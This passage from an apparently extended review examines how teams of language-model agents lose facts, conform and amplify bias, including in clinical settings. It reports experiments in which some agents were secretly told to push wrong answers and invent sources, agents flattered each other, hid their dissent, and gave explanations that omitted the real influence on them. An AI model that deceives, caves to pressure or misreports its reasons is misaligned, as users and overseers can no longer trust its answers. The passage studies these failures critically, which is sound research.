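*J*(*X*, *Y*) = |*X* ∩ *Y*| / |*X* ∪ *Y*|.

The numerator counts the facts that appear in both sets, and the denominator counts those that appear in at least one. For the whole team, *X* contains every fact that any agent received, and *Y* contains every fact that any agent still mentions. Because *X* contains all the facts, the result is the share of facts that at least one agent still mentions.

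The researchers also calculate *J* for each agent's own facts and average the results, but this average can be misleading because, unlike the team score, it falls when agents learn facts from each other. An agent that starts with four facts, keeps them all and learns four more from its colleagues scores 4/8, or 50%, although it has lost nothing.

To measure how far opinions converge, they use stance entropy,

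*H* = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of agents giving each answer and the sum runs over yes and no. With logarithms to base 2, *H* is 1 when the team splits evenly, 0.81 when it splits three to one, and 0 when everyone agrees.

They tested three topologies. Every agent could read every other, or the agents formed a branching tree or a chain and read only their immediate neighbours. The first posts mentioned practically all the critical facts. After three rounds, these shares remained somewhere in the team's messages:

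| | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 3 Flash | Qwen 3.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemmas, all connected | 46.5% | 76.7% | 78.3% |
| Dilemmas, tree | 35.3% | 77.4% | 77.2% |
| Dilemmas, chain | 36.0% | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| News, all connected | 32.2% | 64.8% | 71.5% |
| News, tree | 27.6% | 61.9% | 70.2% |
| News, chain | 27.3% | 63.2% | 70.9% |

GPT-4.1 teams arranged in a tree or a chain lost about 72% of the critical facts in news stories, while their stance entropy (how varied the agents' positions were) fell from round to round. Qwen and Gemini teams lost between 22% and 38%. GPT-4.1's terse style may partly explain the difference. When Wan and colleagues asked each model to describe 100 news articles briefly, GPT-4.1 used 87 words on average, Qwen 133 and Gemini 146.

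An agent that doesn't repeat a fact may still be able to read it, and may well have taken it into account already. In DelibTrace, an agent sees its list of facts only when it writes its first post. After that, its prompt contains the question, its own previous post and the previous posts of the agents it hears from. If an agent leaves a fact out of its second post and none of the posts it receives next repeats it, the agent can no longer read that fact in the third round.

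The losses are therefore real, but the design causes some of them. HiddenBench agents can always return to their own facts, and a clinical team may be able to reopen the patient's record. DelibTrace is more like a team whose agents work from each other's summaries.

Reading other agents' posts seems to increase the loss. On the news stories, GPT-4.1 agents that revised their own posts three times without reading anyone else's lost 19.2 percentage points of critical facts, compared with 67.8 points in a full discussion. The reason may be limited space rather than social pressure, because an agent that has to fit its own view and its response to several others into one paragraph has less room for detail.

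People also disagree about which facts are critical. When three annotators chose the more important of two facts, their choices matched GPT-5's labels 76.7% of the time, and their agreement with each other scored 0.541, where 1 is perfect. The percentages for critical facts therefore depend on some debatable judgments. The teams lost information regardless of which facts are labelled critical, since they kept an even smaller share of all facts than of critical ones.

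It is less clear how often the missing facts cause a wrong decision. Wan and colleagues selected dilemmas on which almost all people agreed and which a single model judged correctly from the full text. Teams got 19.2% of these wrong. But DelibTrace also assigns agents their opening opinions, so some of these errors may come from wrong opinions rather than missing facts.

Encouraging disagreement by telling agents to hold firmly to their original views kept opinions more diverse but hardly changed the number of surviving facts. In another test, the researchers gave one agent a false claim about a news story and the rest true facts. The false claim appeared in 58.9% of the final outputs of fully connected GPT-4.1 teams. GPT-4.1 had recognised all of these claims as false when given the whole article, so the teams failed to use evidence their members held between them.

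### Yielding to numbers, length and style

An agent can have all the facts and still adopt its colleagues' wrong answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) tested this with a chair agent that reads answers and short explanations from five other agents and then decides. They secretly instructed some of the five to argue for a particular wrong answer, inventing sources if necessary, and let the others answer normally.

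One set of questions asks about people in short passages, and the right response is "unknown" when the passage doesn't give the answer. The table gives the chair's accuracy on questions involving race or ethnicity, by the number of agents arguing for a wrong answer. GPT-4o played those agents in all four rows.

| Chair and type of passage | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, answer given | 99.2% | 99.0% | 97.5% | 79.2% | 59.7% | 51.6% |
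| o4-mini, answer given | 99.5% | 99.3% | 98.8% | 88.4% | 82.6% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o, answer not given | 99.0% | 98.9% | 98.7% | 88.2% | 47.4% | 23.7% |
| o4-mini, answer not given | 99.0% | 98.8% | 98.6% | 66.8% | 54.7% | 27.8% |

One or two misleading agents made little difference, but accuracy fell sharply once they were a majority. As chair, o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, held up better, but only when the passage gave the answer. Most of the other models showed a similar drop with three misleading agents. They included Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemma 3 12B and two sizes of Qwen2.5, all now old.

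On a difficult question, several independent opinions are evidence, and a chair that ignored them would also make mistakes. But when the passage states the answer, the number of agents who misread it is irrelevant. Ko and colleagues may have encouraged the chair to count answers by telling it to choose "based on the responses" of the other agents and not to explain itself. A chair told to check every claim against the passage might resist the majority better.

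Real teams also don't usually contain three agents told to mislead, but they can easily contain three that are wrong, since even models from different developers often make the same mistakes. The experiment gives some idea of how a chair may respond to such a majority, although agents that are honestly mistaken may argue less persuasively than agents told to mislead.

Ko and colleagues varied the expertise of the misleading agents by using larger or smaller models. With a small Qwen2.5 7B chair and three misleading agents, accuracy in judging whether a request required an outside tool fell from 46.4% when those agents were 7B models to 28.0% when they were 14B models. The chair did not know which models it was reading, so it was responding to the arguments themselves. Judging by the arguments is unreliable because a capable model can also argue well for a wrong answer.

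The researchers also tested the effect of length by extending a single misleading agent's explanation from one sentence to three paragraphs. With Qwen2.5 14B as the chair, accuracy fell by about 10 points on passages that gave the answer and hardly changed on the others. Longer explanations also contain more invented reasons, so the experiment can't separate the effect of extra words from the effect of extra claims.

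Ko and colleagues found mixed results when they told the misleading agents to stress their credentials, present structured evidence or appeal to emotion. None of these styles was more effective against the 7B chair than plain arguments. On academic questions, the 14B chair was more vulnerable to claims of credibility and logical-sounding arguments. On the passages about people, all three styles lowered its accuracy by up to 7 points when the answer was missing. They had no effect when the text gave the answer, although length still did.

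### Sycophancy between agents

Sycophancy is agreeing with someone even when doing so makes an answer less accurate. Researchers first studied it in chatbots that tell users what they want to hear. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) attributes it largely to training on human ratings, which can reward agreeable answers and discourage confrontation. A sycophantic agent may treat another agent's message much as it would a user's.

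In *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025) examined questions on which debating agents initially disagreed and at least one was right, and measured how often the agents did not all end with the right answer. Two Llama 3.3 70B agents failed on 86.4% of these questions in a test of common sense, and three Qwen3-32B agents failed on 31.7% in a harder test of general knowledge.

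These rates overstate sycophancy, because a debate also counts as a failure when an agent keeps its correct answer but the others never accept it. A team with a high rate can still outscore a single agent. The three Qwen agents scored 72.1% on the general-knowledge test, compared with 66.5% for one agent, though a vote without discussion might have done as well.

Yao and colleagues then wrote personas ranging from a "troublemaker", which is ready to disagree, to a "peacemaker", which puts harmony first. In debates without a judge, teams made up entirely of peacemakers did worst, and a mixture did best. But adding dissent can also make a team less accurate. In HiddenBench, telling one of four agents to oppose the others raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%.

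An agent that publicly agrees with the majority may still give a different answer in private. Mansuri and colleagues tested this by asking each agent for its answer twice in every round, once in the discussion and once in a separate query, where they told it that nobody would see its answer. They counted an agent as withholding dissent when its previous private answer differed from the majority's but it publicly went along with the majority. Agents did this more often when instructed to value cohesion and less often when instructed to answer honestly.

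How much agents withheld also depended on the task. They withheld least on HiddenBench, where each private fact rules out an option and so gives its holder a clear reason to object. They withheld most on MedEInst, a set of medical diagnosis cases in which most private facts are neutral and even the crucial one looks weak beside the shared case description. Clinical evidence is often like this, so success on puzzles with decisive clues may be a poor predictor of how a medical team will perform.

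The researchers also controlled withholding directly in four models. Forcing agents always to withhold removed nearly all the benefit of discussion. Forcing them never to withhold helped only GPT-4o-mini, because the other three, including Gemini 3.8 Flash, already gave the same answers in public and in private. Telling agents to speak up has limited value when their private answers have also shifted to the majority's. Reasoning seems to make that shift more likely. When Mansuri and colleagues switched reasoning off in the same models, agents more often stuck to their own answers in private, and the teams gained more from discussion.

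Agents can also change correct answers for reasons unrelated to agreeableness. *The Cost of Consensus* distinguishes sycophantic conformity from "contextual fragility" and from failures in how a team reaches consensus, and finds that the importance of each varies between models. A switch to the majority's answer therefore doesn't prove that an agent is sycophantic.

### What a transcript can show

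A transcript records which facts the agents mentioned, which agents changed their answers and what they had read before doing so. In the lung-cancer case, it would show whether any agent mentioned the breathing tests before the chest physician conceded.

How agents debate is a more useful guide to whether their answer is correct than whether they agree. *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) scored debates on whether agents revised their views with good reasons, responded to each other, shared influence evenly and avoided converging too early. On 100 exam questions with GPT-4o, Qwen2.5 14B and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the correlation with a correct answer was 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus and 0.52 to 0.57 for the combined process scores, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. When the first majority was wrong, debates with high process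 scores recovered the correct answer in 74% of cases, compared with 40% for those with low scores.

The process scores may count conformity as persuasion. On exam questions, an agent counts as responsive when it switches to an answer that more of the other agents support. Another model judges how well each agent justifies its answer, so an agent that switches just to agree with the others, then writes a plausible justification, could score as well as one that switches because of the evidence.

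An agent's written reasons are a weak guide to what produced its answer, because a model can generate a plausible explanation that leaves out the real influence. In a follow-up, Ko and colleagues asked the chair to explain its decisions. One Qwen2.5 14B chair cited "the majority of the responses" even though the passage contained the answer, so the problem was visible in the transcript. In another case, a single misleading agent argued at length that the passage gave too little information, and the chair adopted that view in almost the same words. Someone reading only the explanation might take it for sensible caution. The researchers could see the influence of length only by comparing short and long versions of the argument.

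Missing text is just as hard to interpret, because a model may use a fact in its instructions without mentioning it. It may also mention a fact that had no effect on its answer. Querying a model privately gives a second source of evidence, but Mansuri and colleagues warn that the answer may reflect the wording of the question and does not prove what the model believes.

A tester can check whether a stated reason mattered by changing it and running the team again. Suppose the lung-cancer team recommends radiotherapy and gives as its reason that the patient's lungs are too weak for surgery. If it recommends radiotherapy just as often over many runs in which her breathing tests are normal, her weak lungs did not decide the case.

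## When does a team magnify social bias, and when does it reduce it?

Discussion tends to magnify a social bias that all the agents share. If only some agents have the bias, discussion may weaken it or spread it to the others, depending on which agents change their positions. Most of the evidence comes from small experiments with models from 2024 and 2025, and few of these experiments involve decisions about patients, pupils or citizens.

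### Where the bias comes from

Bias can come from the base model. A model learns from text in which, for instance, nurses are usually women, and every agent that runs on it shares that association. *Bias Amplification in Multi-Agent Network* (Berjawi, Fenza and Khatoun, 2026) suggests how far a shared leaning can shift a team's views. Fifty Llama 3.2 agents discussed four policy proposals for ten rounds and rated their agreement from −2 to +2, starting from mild views that averaged about zero. Average agreement hardly changed on AI regulation, but it rose by 0.66 on vaccine mandates, 0.77 on strong climate action and 0.78 on stricter immigration rules.

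These proposals appeal to different political camps, so the model may simply tend to agree with whatever proposal it reads. Reversing the wording of each proposal would have helped to show whether it does.

A persona can add a leaning that the model lacks. Berjawi and colleagues also ran the discussions with some of the 50 agents set to hold and argue for strong agreement in every round. Two such agents raised the others' average view on AI regulation by 0.25, and ten raised it by 1.49, out of a possible rise of about 2. The study tested political opinion, not the treatment of social groups, but an agent with a prejudiced persona could spread its prejudice in the same way. Researchers have also put deliberately biased agents in teams that predict which students will fail.

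Information can bias an agent even when it has nothing to do with the person under discussion. Li, Gao and Wang (2026), in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm*, asked Gemini agents which of three equally qualified visa applicants, aged 40, 60 and 90, to prioritise. An agent first gave the youngest a probability of 0.4 and the others 0.3 each. When the researchers added a sentence about young people often being behind innovative achievements, the first agent in a chain of four gave the youngest applicant 0.6, the second raised this to 0.7, and the last two kept it at 0.7.

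Most of that change came from the added sentence and only a little from the discussion. The instructions had also told the agents to consider age, race and gender, so the example mainly shows how readily a model uses a cue when its instructions allow it.

If each agent in a team slightly prefers the same option and then moves towards whatever most of the others chose, that slight preference can grow into a strong one over several rounds.

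### Three measures of bias

Suppose a team decides which of 200 patients to refer to a rehabilitation programme, and half of the men and half of the women would benefit.

| | 100 men | 100 women | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Referrals among the 50 who would benefit | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) | 20 points |
| Referrals among the 50 who would not | 10 (20%) | 0 (0%) | 20 points |
| All referrals | 50% | 30% | 20 points |
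| Correct decisions | 80% | 80% | 0 points |

The accuracy difference is the gap between the groups in the share of correct decisions. Here it is zero, although 20 women but only 10 men don't get treatment that would help them.

Demographic parity requires the team to refer the same share of each group, regardless of who would benefit. This team's referral rates differ by 20 percentage points between groups.

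Equalized odds requires the true-positive rate and the false-positive rate to match across groups. The true-positive rate is the share of people who would benefit from a referral that the team refers, and the false-positive rate is the share of people who would not benefit that it refers. Both rates differ by 20 points here. Some researchers add the two gaps and others report the larger one, so the same team could score 40 or 20.

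A team can't always satisfy all three measures. If 50% of men but 30% of women would benefit, a team that made no mistakes would have no accuracy difference and would satisfy equalized odds, but it would miss demographic parity by 20 percentage points. Whether that is unfair depends on why fewer women would benefit and whether the records used to judge benefit are accurate.

### How a small leaning becomes a large majority

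Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, starts from a formula that physicists use to describe how the atoms in a magnet line up:

*m*(*t*+1) = tanh[β(*J* *m*(*t*) + *h*)].

- *m*(*t*) is the balance of opinion in round *t*. Each agent counts as +1 if it picks the favoured option and −1 if it picks the other, and *m* is the average. The share of agents on the favoured side is (1 + *m*)/2.
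- *h* is each agent's own leaning towards the favoured option.
- *J* is the strength of conformity, or how much the others' choices weigh with an agent.
- β measures how consistently agents follow these two influences. It is 1/*T*, where *T* is the amount of randomness in their choices.
- tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps the result between −1 and 1. For small inputs it changes almost nothing, so tanh(0.05) is about 0.05.

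Suppose a team starts evenly split (*m* = 0) and each agent leans slightly towards the same side (β*h* = 0.05). The table gives the share of agents on that side after repeated use of the formula.

| Updates | Weak conformity (β*J* = 0.5) | Strong conformity (β*J* = 1.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 52.5% |
| 2 | 53.7% | 56.2% |
| 3 | 54.4% | 61.6% |
| 5 | 54.8% | 77.5% |
| 10 | 55.0% | 93.7% |

Moving from weak to strong conformity raises the share of agents that settle on the same side from about 55% (*m* near 0.1) to about 94% (*m* near 0.88), even though the agents' own leaning is the same.

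The turning point is β*J* = 1. While the imbalance *m* is small, each round roughly multiplies it by β*J* and adds β*h*. If β*J* is below 1, the imbalance levels off at about β*h*/(1 − β*J*), which is 0.05/0.5 = 0.1 in the first case. If β*J* is above 1, each round enlarges the imbalance until nearly all the agents agree and the curve flattens.

Strong conformity magnifies luck as well as bias. Suppose 11 agents each have a 52.5% chance of choosing the favoured option at first. In about 22% of such teams, four or fewer agents will choose it. With β*J* = 1.5, the formula predicts that support in those teams will then fall until only 8% of agents choose the favoured option. Ignoring any random variation in later rounds, the average share across all the 11-agent teams would still rise from 52.5% to about 75%, but one strongly one-sided team is poor evidence of bias because luck in the first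 choices could have produced it.

The formula also helps explain why debate can change the average opinion, which stayed the same in Choi and colleagues' mathematical model. In Okawa's model, agents can overreact to a narrow majority, which shifts the average.

### Tests of the conformity model

For language-model teams, Okawa replaces *J* with the agent's tendency to conform multiplied by the number of other agents whose answers it reads. She equates *T* with the sampling temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Teams should therefore become more one-sided when the temperature is lower, when agents conform more or when they read more of each other's answers. In a team of about ten, the change should be gradual rather than sudden.

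Okawa tested this on two artificial tasks. In one, agents chose between two meaningless symbols. In the other, they read one of 33 workplace scenarios and gave the first of two tasks, such as coordinating security or arranging food, to either Jane or John. The agents saw each other's answers but not the reasons for them. She could also make one answer artificially more likely, to see how much a bias of known size would shift the team's answers.

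Even a weak push made teams nearly unanimous at low temperatures, often within a few rounds, but it had much less effect at high temperatures. Agreement was weaker when each agent read fewer of the others, as the formula predicts.

However, the temperature results make discussion look more influential than it was. At a temperature near zero, a model almost always gives its most likely answer, so 11 copies with the same slight preference will mostly agree before any discussion. The imbalance did grow over the first rounds, but some of the final agreement would have occurred without them.

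Okawa fitted the formula to the debates about Jane and John and found that DeepSeek V3 conformed most, while the Llama models conformed somewhat. The GPT-4.1 models had negative conformity, meaning that their agents tended to move away from the majority. Conformity therefore can't explain why GPT-4.1 Nano teams were nearly unanimous at low temperatures. Their agreement probably reflects each copy's own preference.

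Mixing models narrowed the range of results somewhat. Okawa ran teams of three at a temperature of 1.2 and varied the artificial push. When all three agents ran on the same model, the final share choosing one of the options ranged from about 15% to 75%. When one agent ran on GPT-4.1, one on Llama 3.1 405B and one on DeepSeek V3, the share ranged from 25% to 60%. The formula closely predicted the mixed-team results from the single-model results, which is good evidence that it describes these simple tasks well.

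In one of her two realistic tasks, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents recommended how to invest $10,000, and the bias was a preference for American or technology shares. In the other, six copies of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 judged pairs of chatbot answers, and the bias was a preference for answers from their own model. Both biases were stronger at low temperatures, and giving the agents different temperatures reduced them. Neither task involved demographic groups, so it is unknown whether different temperatures would also reduce racial or sex bias in a medical team.

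Raising the temperature would be a poor remedy in a hospital. It makes a team less uniform by making every agent's answers more random, so two identical patients become more likely to get different treatment, and it leaves the underlying preference unchanged.

### Credit and income decisions

Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, directly tested for differences between men and women. They built 20 teams from ten models, including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Nearly all the teams had three different models. Twelve teams predicted whether each of 488 people earned more than $50,000 a year, and the other eight predicted whether each of 763 customers of a German bank was a high credit risk.

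The agents read a short profile, gave an answer with a reason and discussed it until they all agreed or had completed five rounds. Most teams did this in two formats. In one, agents built on the discussion so far, and in the other, they first drafted answers independently. The profiles stated each person's sex. The income profiles also gave family roles such as "Husband", so deleting the stated sex would not have hidden it.

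Madigan and colleagues compared the gaps between men and women in each team's predictions with the gaps in the predictions each member made alone. On the income data, the gap fell by a median of 3% for accuracy, 29% for equalized odds and 12% for false-positive rates. But it rose by a median of 6% for precision, the share of people predicted to earn over $50,000 who really do.

The paper's summary of its results on the credit data is less reliable because it conflicts with the gaps the paper lists for each team. For example, in the summary the gap in true-positive rates falls by a median of 80%, but the median fall calculated from the listed gaps is about 3%.

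The researchers are most concerned about the minority of cases in which the gap grew a lot. In the most extreme 1% of income comparisons, the accuracy gap more than doubled and the precision gap grew about tenfold. They conclude that developers can't predict a team's bias from its members and must test the team as a whole.

The first example is a team of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Nemo. On the income data, their accuracy differences were 0.109, 0.108 and 0.115 alone, and 0.133 or 0.136 as a team, depending on the format. With 488 people, that increase is too small to distinguish from chance. If a third of them were women, a rise from 0.109 to 0.133 would mean that the result changed between right and wrong for about four women or eight men.

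The margin of error on a single gap of this size would be about ±0.07, so the gap is probably real. A change in the gap is somewhat easier to detect, because the team and the single model judged the same people and much of the chance variation cancels out. But if only one of the two was right on just 5% of the people, the margin of error on the change would still be about ±0.04. Reliably detecting a change of 0.024 would take thousands of people.

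The very large increases are mostly a result of dividing by a small number. Madigan and colleagues calculate

change = (team's gap − member's gap) / member's gap,

which explodes when the member's gap is close to zero. On the credit data, GPT-4o mini had an accuracy difference of 0.006 alone and belonged to a team with one of 0.044. That counts as an increase of more than 600%, although the gap grew by less than four percentage points. It was also smaller than the 0.052 of another member, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

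The tenfold growth in the precision gap has a similar explanation. The gap was 0.023 for Grok 4 alone and 0.256 for its team with GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. But Claude Sonnet 4 alone was slightly more biased than the team, with a gap of 0.277.

A more informative test is whether a team's gap falls outside the range of its members' gaps. The counts below are based on the accuracy differences that Madigan and colleagues list, with each format counted as a separate result.

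| Team's accuracy difference | Income | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Larger than every member's | 3 | 0 |
| Within the members' range | 12 | 11 |
| Smaller than every member's | 6 | 5 |

A team's gap was therefore more likely to be smaller than every member's gap than to be larger than every member's gap. One plausible reason is that different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel out when the models have to agree. Chance probably explains some of these results too, since even a perfectly fair system would show an average gap of about 0.03 on the income sample.

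The advice to test the whole team still holds, because the members' gaps often leave a wide range of possible gaps for the team, and a team within that range may still be much more biased than its least biased member. The test should also record which group does worse. Madigan and colleagues ignore the direction of each gap, so a team that switched from favouring men to favouring women by the same amount would appear unchanged.

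### Bias along a chain

Li and colleagues also tested whether bias grows when agents work in sequence, using 70 scenarios about matters such as visas, jobs and kidney transplants. Each scenario had three candidates of different ages, sexes and races. Four agents took turns reading the explanations of all the agents before them, dividing a probability of 1 among the candidates, and explaining their choice.

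The researchers measured how unevenly an agent divided the probability, using the Gini coefficient, which economists use for inequality of income. With three candidates, as Li and colleagues calculate it in their worked example, it is

*G* = 2(*p*_max − *p*_min)/3,

where *p*_max and *p*_min are the highest and lowest probabilities. It is 0 when all three candidates get the same probability. It rises from 0.27 for a division of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 to 0.40 for one of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

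*G* rose by 22% to 65% between the first agent and the fourth in seven of the eight models. For GPT-4o, it rose from 0.077 to 0.109, which means the average distance between the most and least favoured candidates grew from about 12 percentage points to 16. For DeepSeek-R1, the distance grew from about 40 points to 58. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, *G* fell by 20%.

Giving the agents different professions, such as doctor, lawyer, engineer and merchant, did not stop the unevenness from growing in most models. An agent assigned to criticise the earlier analyses often reduced it, but it usually grew again when the next agent wrote the summary. Agents that read only the previous agent's explanation became less extreme than agents that read all the earlier explanations, which fits Okawa's prediction about the number of messages each agent reads.

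Mixing two models gave a result between those of the single-model teams. In a more complex team that repeated its discussion four times, the final score was 2.04 times the first agent's with GPT-4o mini, 1.20 times with DeepSeek-R1 and 1.44 times with both. Adding a second model therefore helped or hurt depending on which model the team started with.

Some of this may not be social bias, because the score measures how strongly the agents prefer one candidate, whatever their reason. In one scenario, three patients aged 50, 80 and 90 need the same kidney. The first agent gave the 50-year-old a probability of 0.8 because younger patients usually live longer after a transplant, and the last agent gave him 0.9. Ethicists disagree about how much age should count in such decisions, but a stronger preference for the patient likely to live longest is different from prejudice.

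An even division does not prove fairness either. In a scenario about whom to meet for a date, the first three agents increasingly favoured a 40-year-old over candidates aged 70 and 90. The fourth then divided the probability almost equally, which would count as a sharp fall in bias. But its explanation was about an insurance claim for water damage, so it was apparently not answering the question.

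Li and colleagues looked at who benefited in one set of chains. With DeepSeek-V3, the last agent tended to choose younger people, women and Black people. This result describes only the end of the chain, and the first agent may have had the same preferences. Comparing the chain with one agent that revised its own answer four times would also help isolate the effect of using a team, because a model may become more certain just by going over a question again.

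### When one agent objects to another's bias

The most encouraging evidence comes from *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (2026), in which Chaki, Gourru and Velcin had two agents negotiate how to divide scarce hospital resources among eight fictional patients. The standard version had three intensive-care beds, two ventilators, three surgery slots, 80 hours of nursing and limited amounts of two drugs. The agents proposed plans and criticised each other's over three rounds.

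Chaki and colleagues ran 600 debates between pairs of agents, using Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B, two open models from 2024. One agent in each pair received passages from a work of moral philosophy, such as John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*, to guide its decisions. The other had either no such guidance or instructions to favour patients who were white, young, male, wealthy and citizens.

Each patient's score was the share of needed resources that the plan provided. A patient who needed an intensive-care bed, a ventilator and nursing but got only nursing would score one third. The table gives the average score of the worst-off patient in each agent's final plan when the partner was biased.

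| Guidance | Guided agent's plan | Biased agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian: maximise the total benefit | 0.462 | 0.233 |
| Egalitarian: treat patients equally | 0.615 | 0.283 |
| Rawlsian: do the best for the worst-off | 0.593 | 0.061 |
| Prioritarian: give extra weight to the disadvantaged | 0.711 | 0.503 |
| Care ethics: attend to dependence and relationships | 0.615 | 0.185 |

The biased agent had the same instructions and the same 50 groups of patients in every row, but its worst-off patient got 6% of the needed resources when its guided partner followed Rawls and 50% when the partner was prioritarian. The partner's arguments must therefore have affected the biased agent.

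Chaki and colleagues conclude that a guided agent can moderate a biased one by challenging its reasons. The size of that effect is hard to judge because the table doesn't include the biased agent's opening plans or its plans without a guided partner. The biased agent also influenced the guided one. When the Rawlsian agent had a biased partner, the worst-off patient in its own plan scored 0.593, compared with 0.668 when the partner had no guidance.

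They also describe the result as a joint allocation, but the scores are for two separate plans that often still differed widely, and a hospital can carry out only one. If a chair chose the guided agent's plan, the biased agent would have done limited damage, but choosing the biased agent's plan would lose most of the benefit of the debate. The rule for choosing the final plan may therefore affect fairness as much as the discussion does.

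Negotiation can also make a plan worse. In one debate that the researchers print in full, a utilitarian agent and an unguided one ended up with plans that gave out 50 and 53 units of a drug when the hospital had only 45. The worst-off patient's score in the utilitarian agent's plan fell from 0.50 in the first round to 0.25 in the last.

A stronger test would hide the prejudice, because the biased agent was told to state its preferences openly, and another agent can easily recognise and reject an argument that white patients deserve more care. In a real team, bias is more likely to look like clinical judgment, such as a claim that a patient from a poor area won't keep up with the treatment. An agent with passages from Rawls in its instructions might accept that claim as a medical fact and plan care on that basis.

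## What goes wrong in clinical agent teams?

Clinical agent teams often pass on a misreading instead of catching it, and their chairs can settle a disagreement by rank or head count without rechecking the patient's record. How often these failures happen depends on the model, the chair's instructions and what the agents pass to one another. The largest count of such failures comes from Zhu and colleagues' audit of 14,400 cases.

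### How the audit worked

Zhu and colleagues developed MedAgentAudit, a process audit that examines a team's intermediate messages as well as its final answer, and applied it to six team designs. Two, MedAgents and MDAgents, are the specialist panels from 2023 and 2024 described earlier. In ColaCare, specialists review a chair's draft until they approve it. In MAC, general experts debate until a supervisor decides they agree. HealthcareAgent sends a first diagnosis to reviewers who look for ethical problems, emergencies and medical errors. In ReConcile, the agents read each other's answers and then vote, with votes weighted by confidence.

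The teams answered multiple-choice questions from six datasets. Three are text-only and cover medical exams and published research. The other three ask about pathology images or scans. Each of the six team designs answered 100 questions from each dataset, using four models per dataset, for a total of 14,400 cases. All the agents in a team ran on the same model. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash answered both kinds of question. DeepSeek-V3.2 and a small Qwen3 model answered only the text questions, and GLM-4.6V and a small Qwen3-VL model answered only the image questions.

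To decide which kinds of failure to count, the researchers collected 3,600 transcripts and had GPT-5.2 label the failures in 720 of them. Two clinical experts merged the labels into ten types. A separate auditor agent then checked every case at fixed points without interfering. It labelled things as failures somewhat more readily than doctors did, so the rates below are probably a little high.

| Phase | Failure | Share of cases |
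|---|---|---|
| Reading the case | Inventing a fact or a feature of an image | 16.63% |
| Reading the case | Answering without using the image or other required source | 4.59% |
| Discussion | Choosing specialists who don't fit the question | 22.71% |
| Discussion | Giving a general answer with no specialist reasoning | 42.73% |
| Discussion | Repeating first views | 98.42% |
| Discussion | Leaving a conflict unresolved | 9.33% |
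| Decision | Overruling a correct minority | 5.11% |
| Decision | Accepting a view because of the agent's role (authority bias) | 28.76% |
| Decision | Ignoring contradictions between the agents' reasons | 5.48% |
| Decision | Changing the conclusion between rounds | 18.53% |

The rates for ill-chosen specialists and changed conclusions cover only the teams and cases in which those failures could occur.

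In one pathology case, the error began when an agent first looked at the image. The agent chose the correct option, A, but mistook the specimen's label for a surgical clamp and described the image as an operation in progress. Later agents built on this description, and the team unanimously chose B, which was wrong. Scoring the agent's first answer would not have revealed the problem, because that answer was right. Another round of discussion would have helped little unless someone looked at the image again.

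Teams had much more trouble with images than with text. In one of the radiology datasets, agents invented findings in 36% of cases. Authority bias affected 41% to 48% of cases in the three image datasets and fewer than 25% in each of the text datasets. Some teams also lacked the right expertise. For a slide of cervical tissue, MedAgents assembled a radiologist, an internist and a surgeon, but no pathologist. In the pathology dataset, 79% of role assignments had this kind of mismatch.

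### What the rates mean

The highest rate in the table, 98.42% for repetition, is the least informative. It is the share of cases in which the auditor found repetition at one or more checks. The rate at a single check was 86.89%, and two independent checks at that rate would find repetition at least once in 98.3% of cases. Repetition is also not always a fault, because an agent that read the case correctly has good reason to give the same answer again. The figure supports the general point that later rounds rarely add new evidence, but doctors can't use repetition to identify the bad cases because it occurs in nearly all cases.

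Teams overruled a correct minority in 5.11% of all cases, including the many in which the agents agreed or the majority was right. The rate is higher among only the cases with a correct minority. If those made up 15% of all cases, for example, the teams would have overruled the minority in about a third of them. This is also the failure most directly tied to a wrong answer, since one of the agents had already found the right one.

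Two radiology cases show that the problem is hard to fix with a simple rule. In one, two specialist agents read a pelvic scan one way, and the chair adopted the opposite answer because it came from the agent labelled "Radiology". In the other, the radiology agent correctly reported that the ventricles of the brain were enlarged, but the chair sided with two other agents that read them as normal. Both chairs needed to check the scan. A rule of trusting the relevant specialist would have helped in the second case, but the auditor objected to the chair doing exactly that in the first.

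Agreement on an answer can also hide disagreement about the reasons. Three specialists chose option E in a question about cancer staging but relied on incompatible rules for classifying lymph nodes. The chair attributed the differences to terminology. This may not matter on an exam, but with a real patient the rule could also determine the next treatment, and the doctor reading the summary would not know that the specialists had applied different rules.

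Zhu and colleagues also warn that real cases are more complicated than their exam questions, which don't include changing test results, patients' preferences or a long medical history. Teams that can search a record or order tests may fail in other ways.

### Do chairs become more deferential in later rounds?

Zhu and colleagues report that authority bias grows as a discussion goes on. The auditor found it in 35.30% of the chairs' first summaries, 63.23% of their second and 68.75% of their third. In most of these designs, however, discussion stops when the agents agree, so the second and third summaries come only from cases that were still in dispute. The increase may therefore reflect which cases remained, rather than chairs relying more on rank as they go over a case again.

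This selection could produce the whole rise by itself. In MedAgents, the rate went from 42.4% in the first round to 69.6% in the second. Suppose that a fifth of the cases reached the second round, and that the rate in those cases was 69.6% in both rounds. If it was 35.6% in the cases that ended early, the average for the first round would be

0.2 × 69.6% + 0.8 × 35.6% = 42.4%,

which matches the observed figure, although no chair became any more deferential.

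Another MedAgents result suggests that the mix of cases did change sharply. Unresolved conflicts rose from 4.7% of checks in the first review to 76.4% in the second round's analysis. Agents are unlikely to have become that much worse at resolving conflicts in one round. More likely, the cases without conflicts had already finished.

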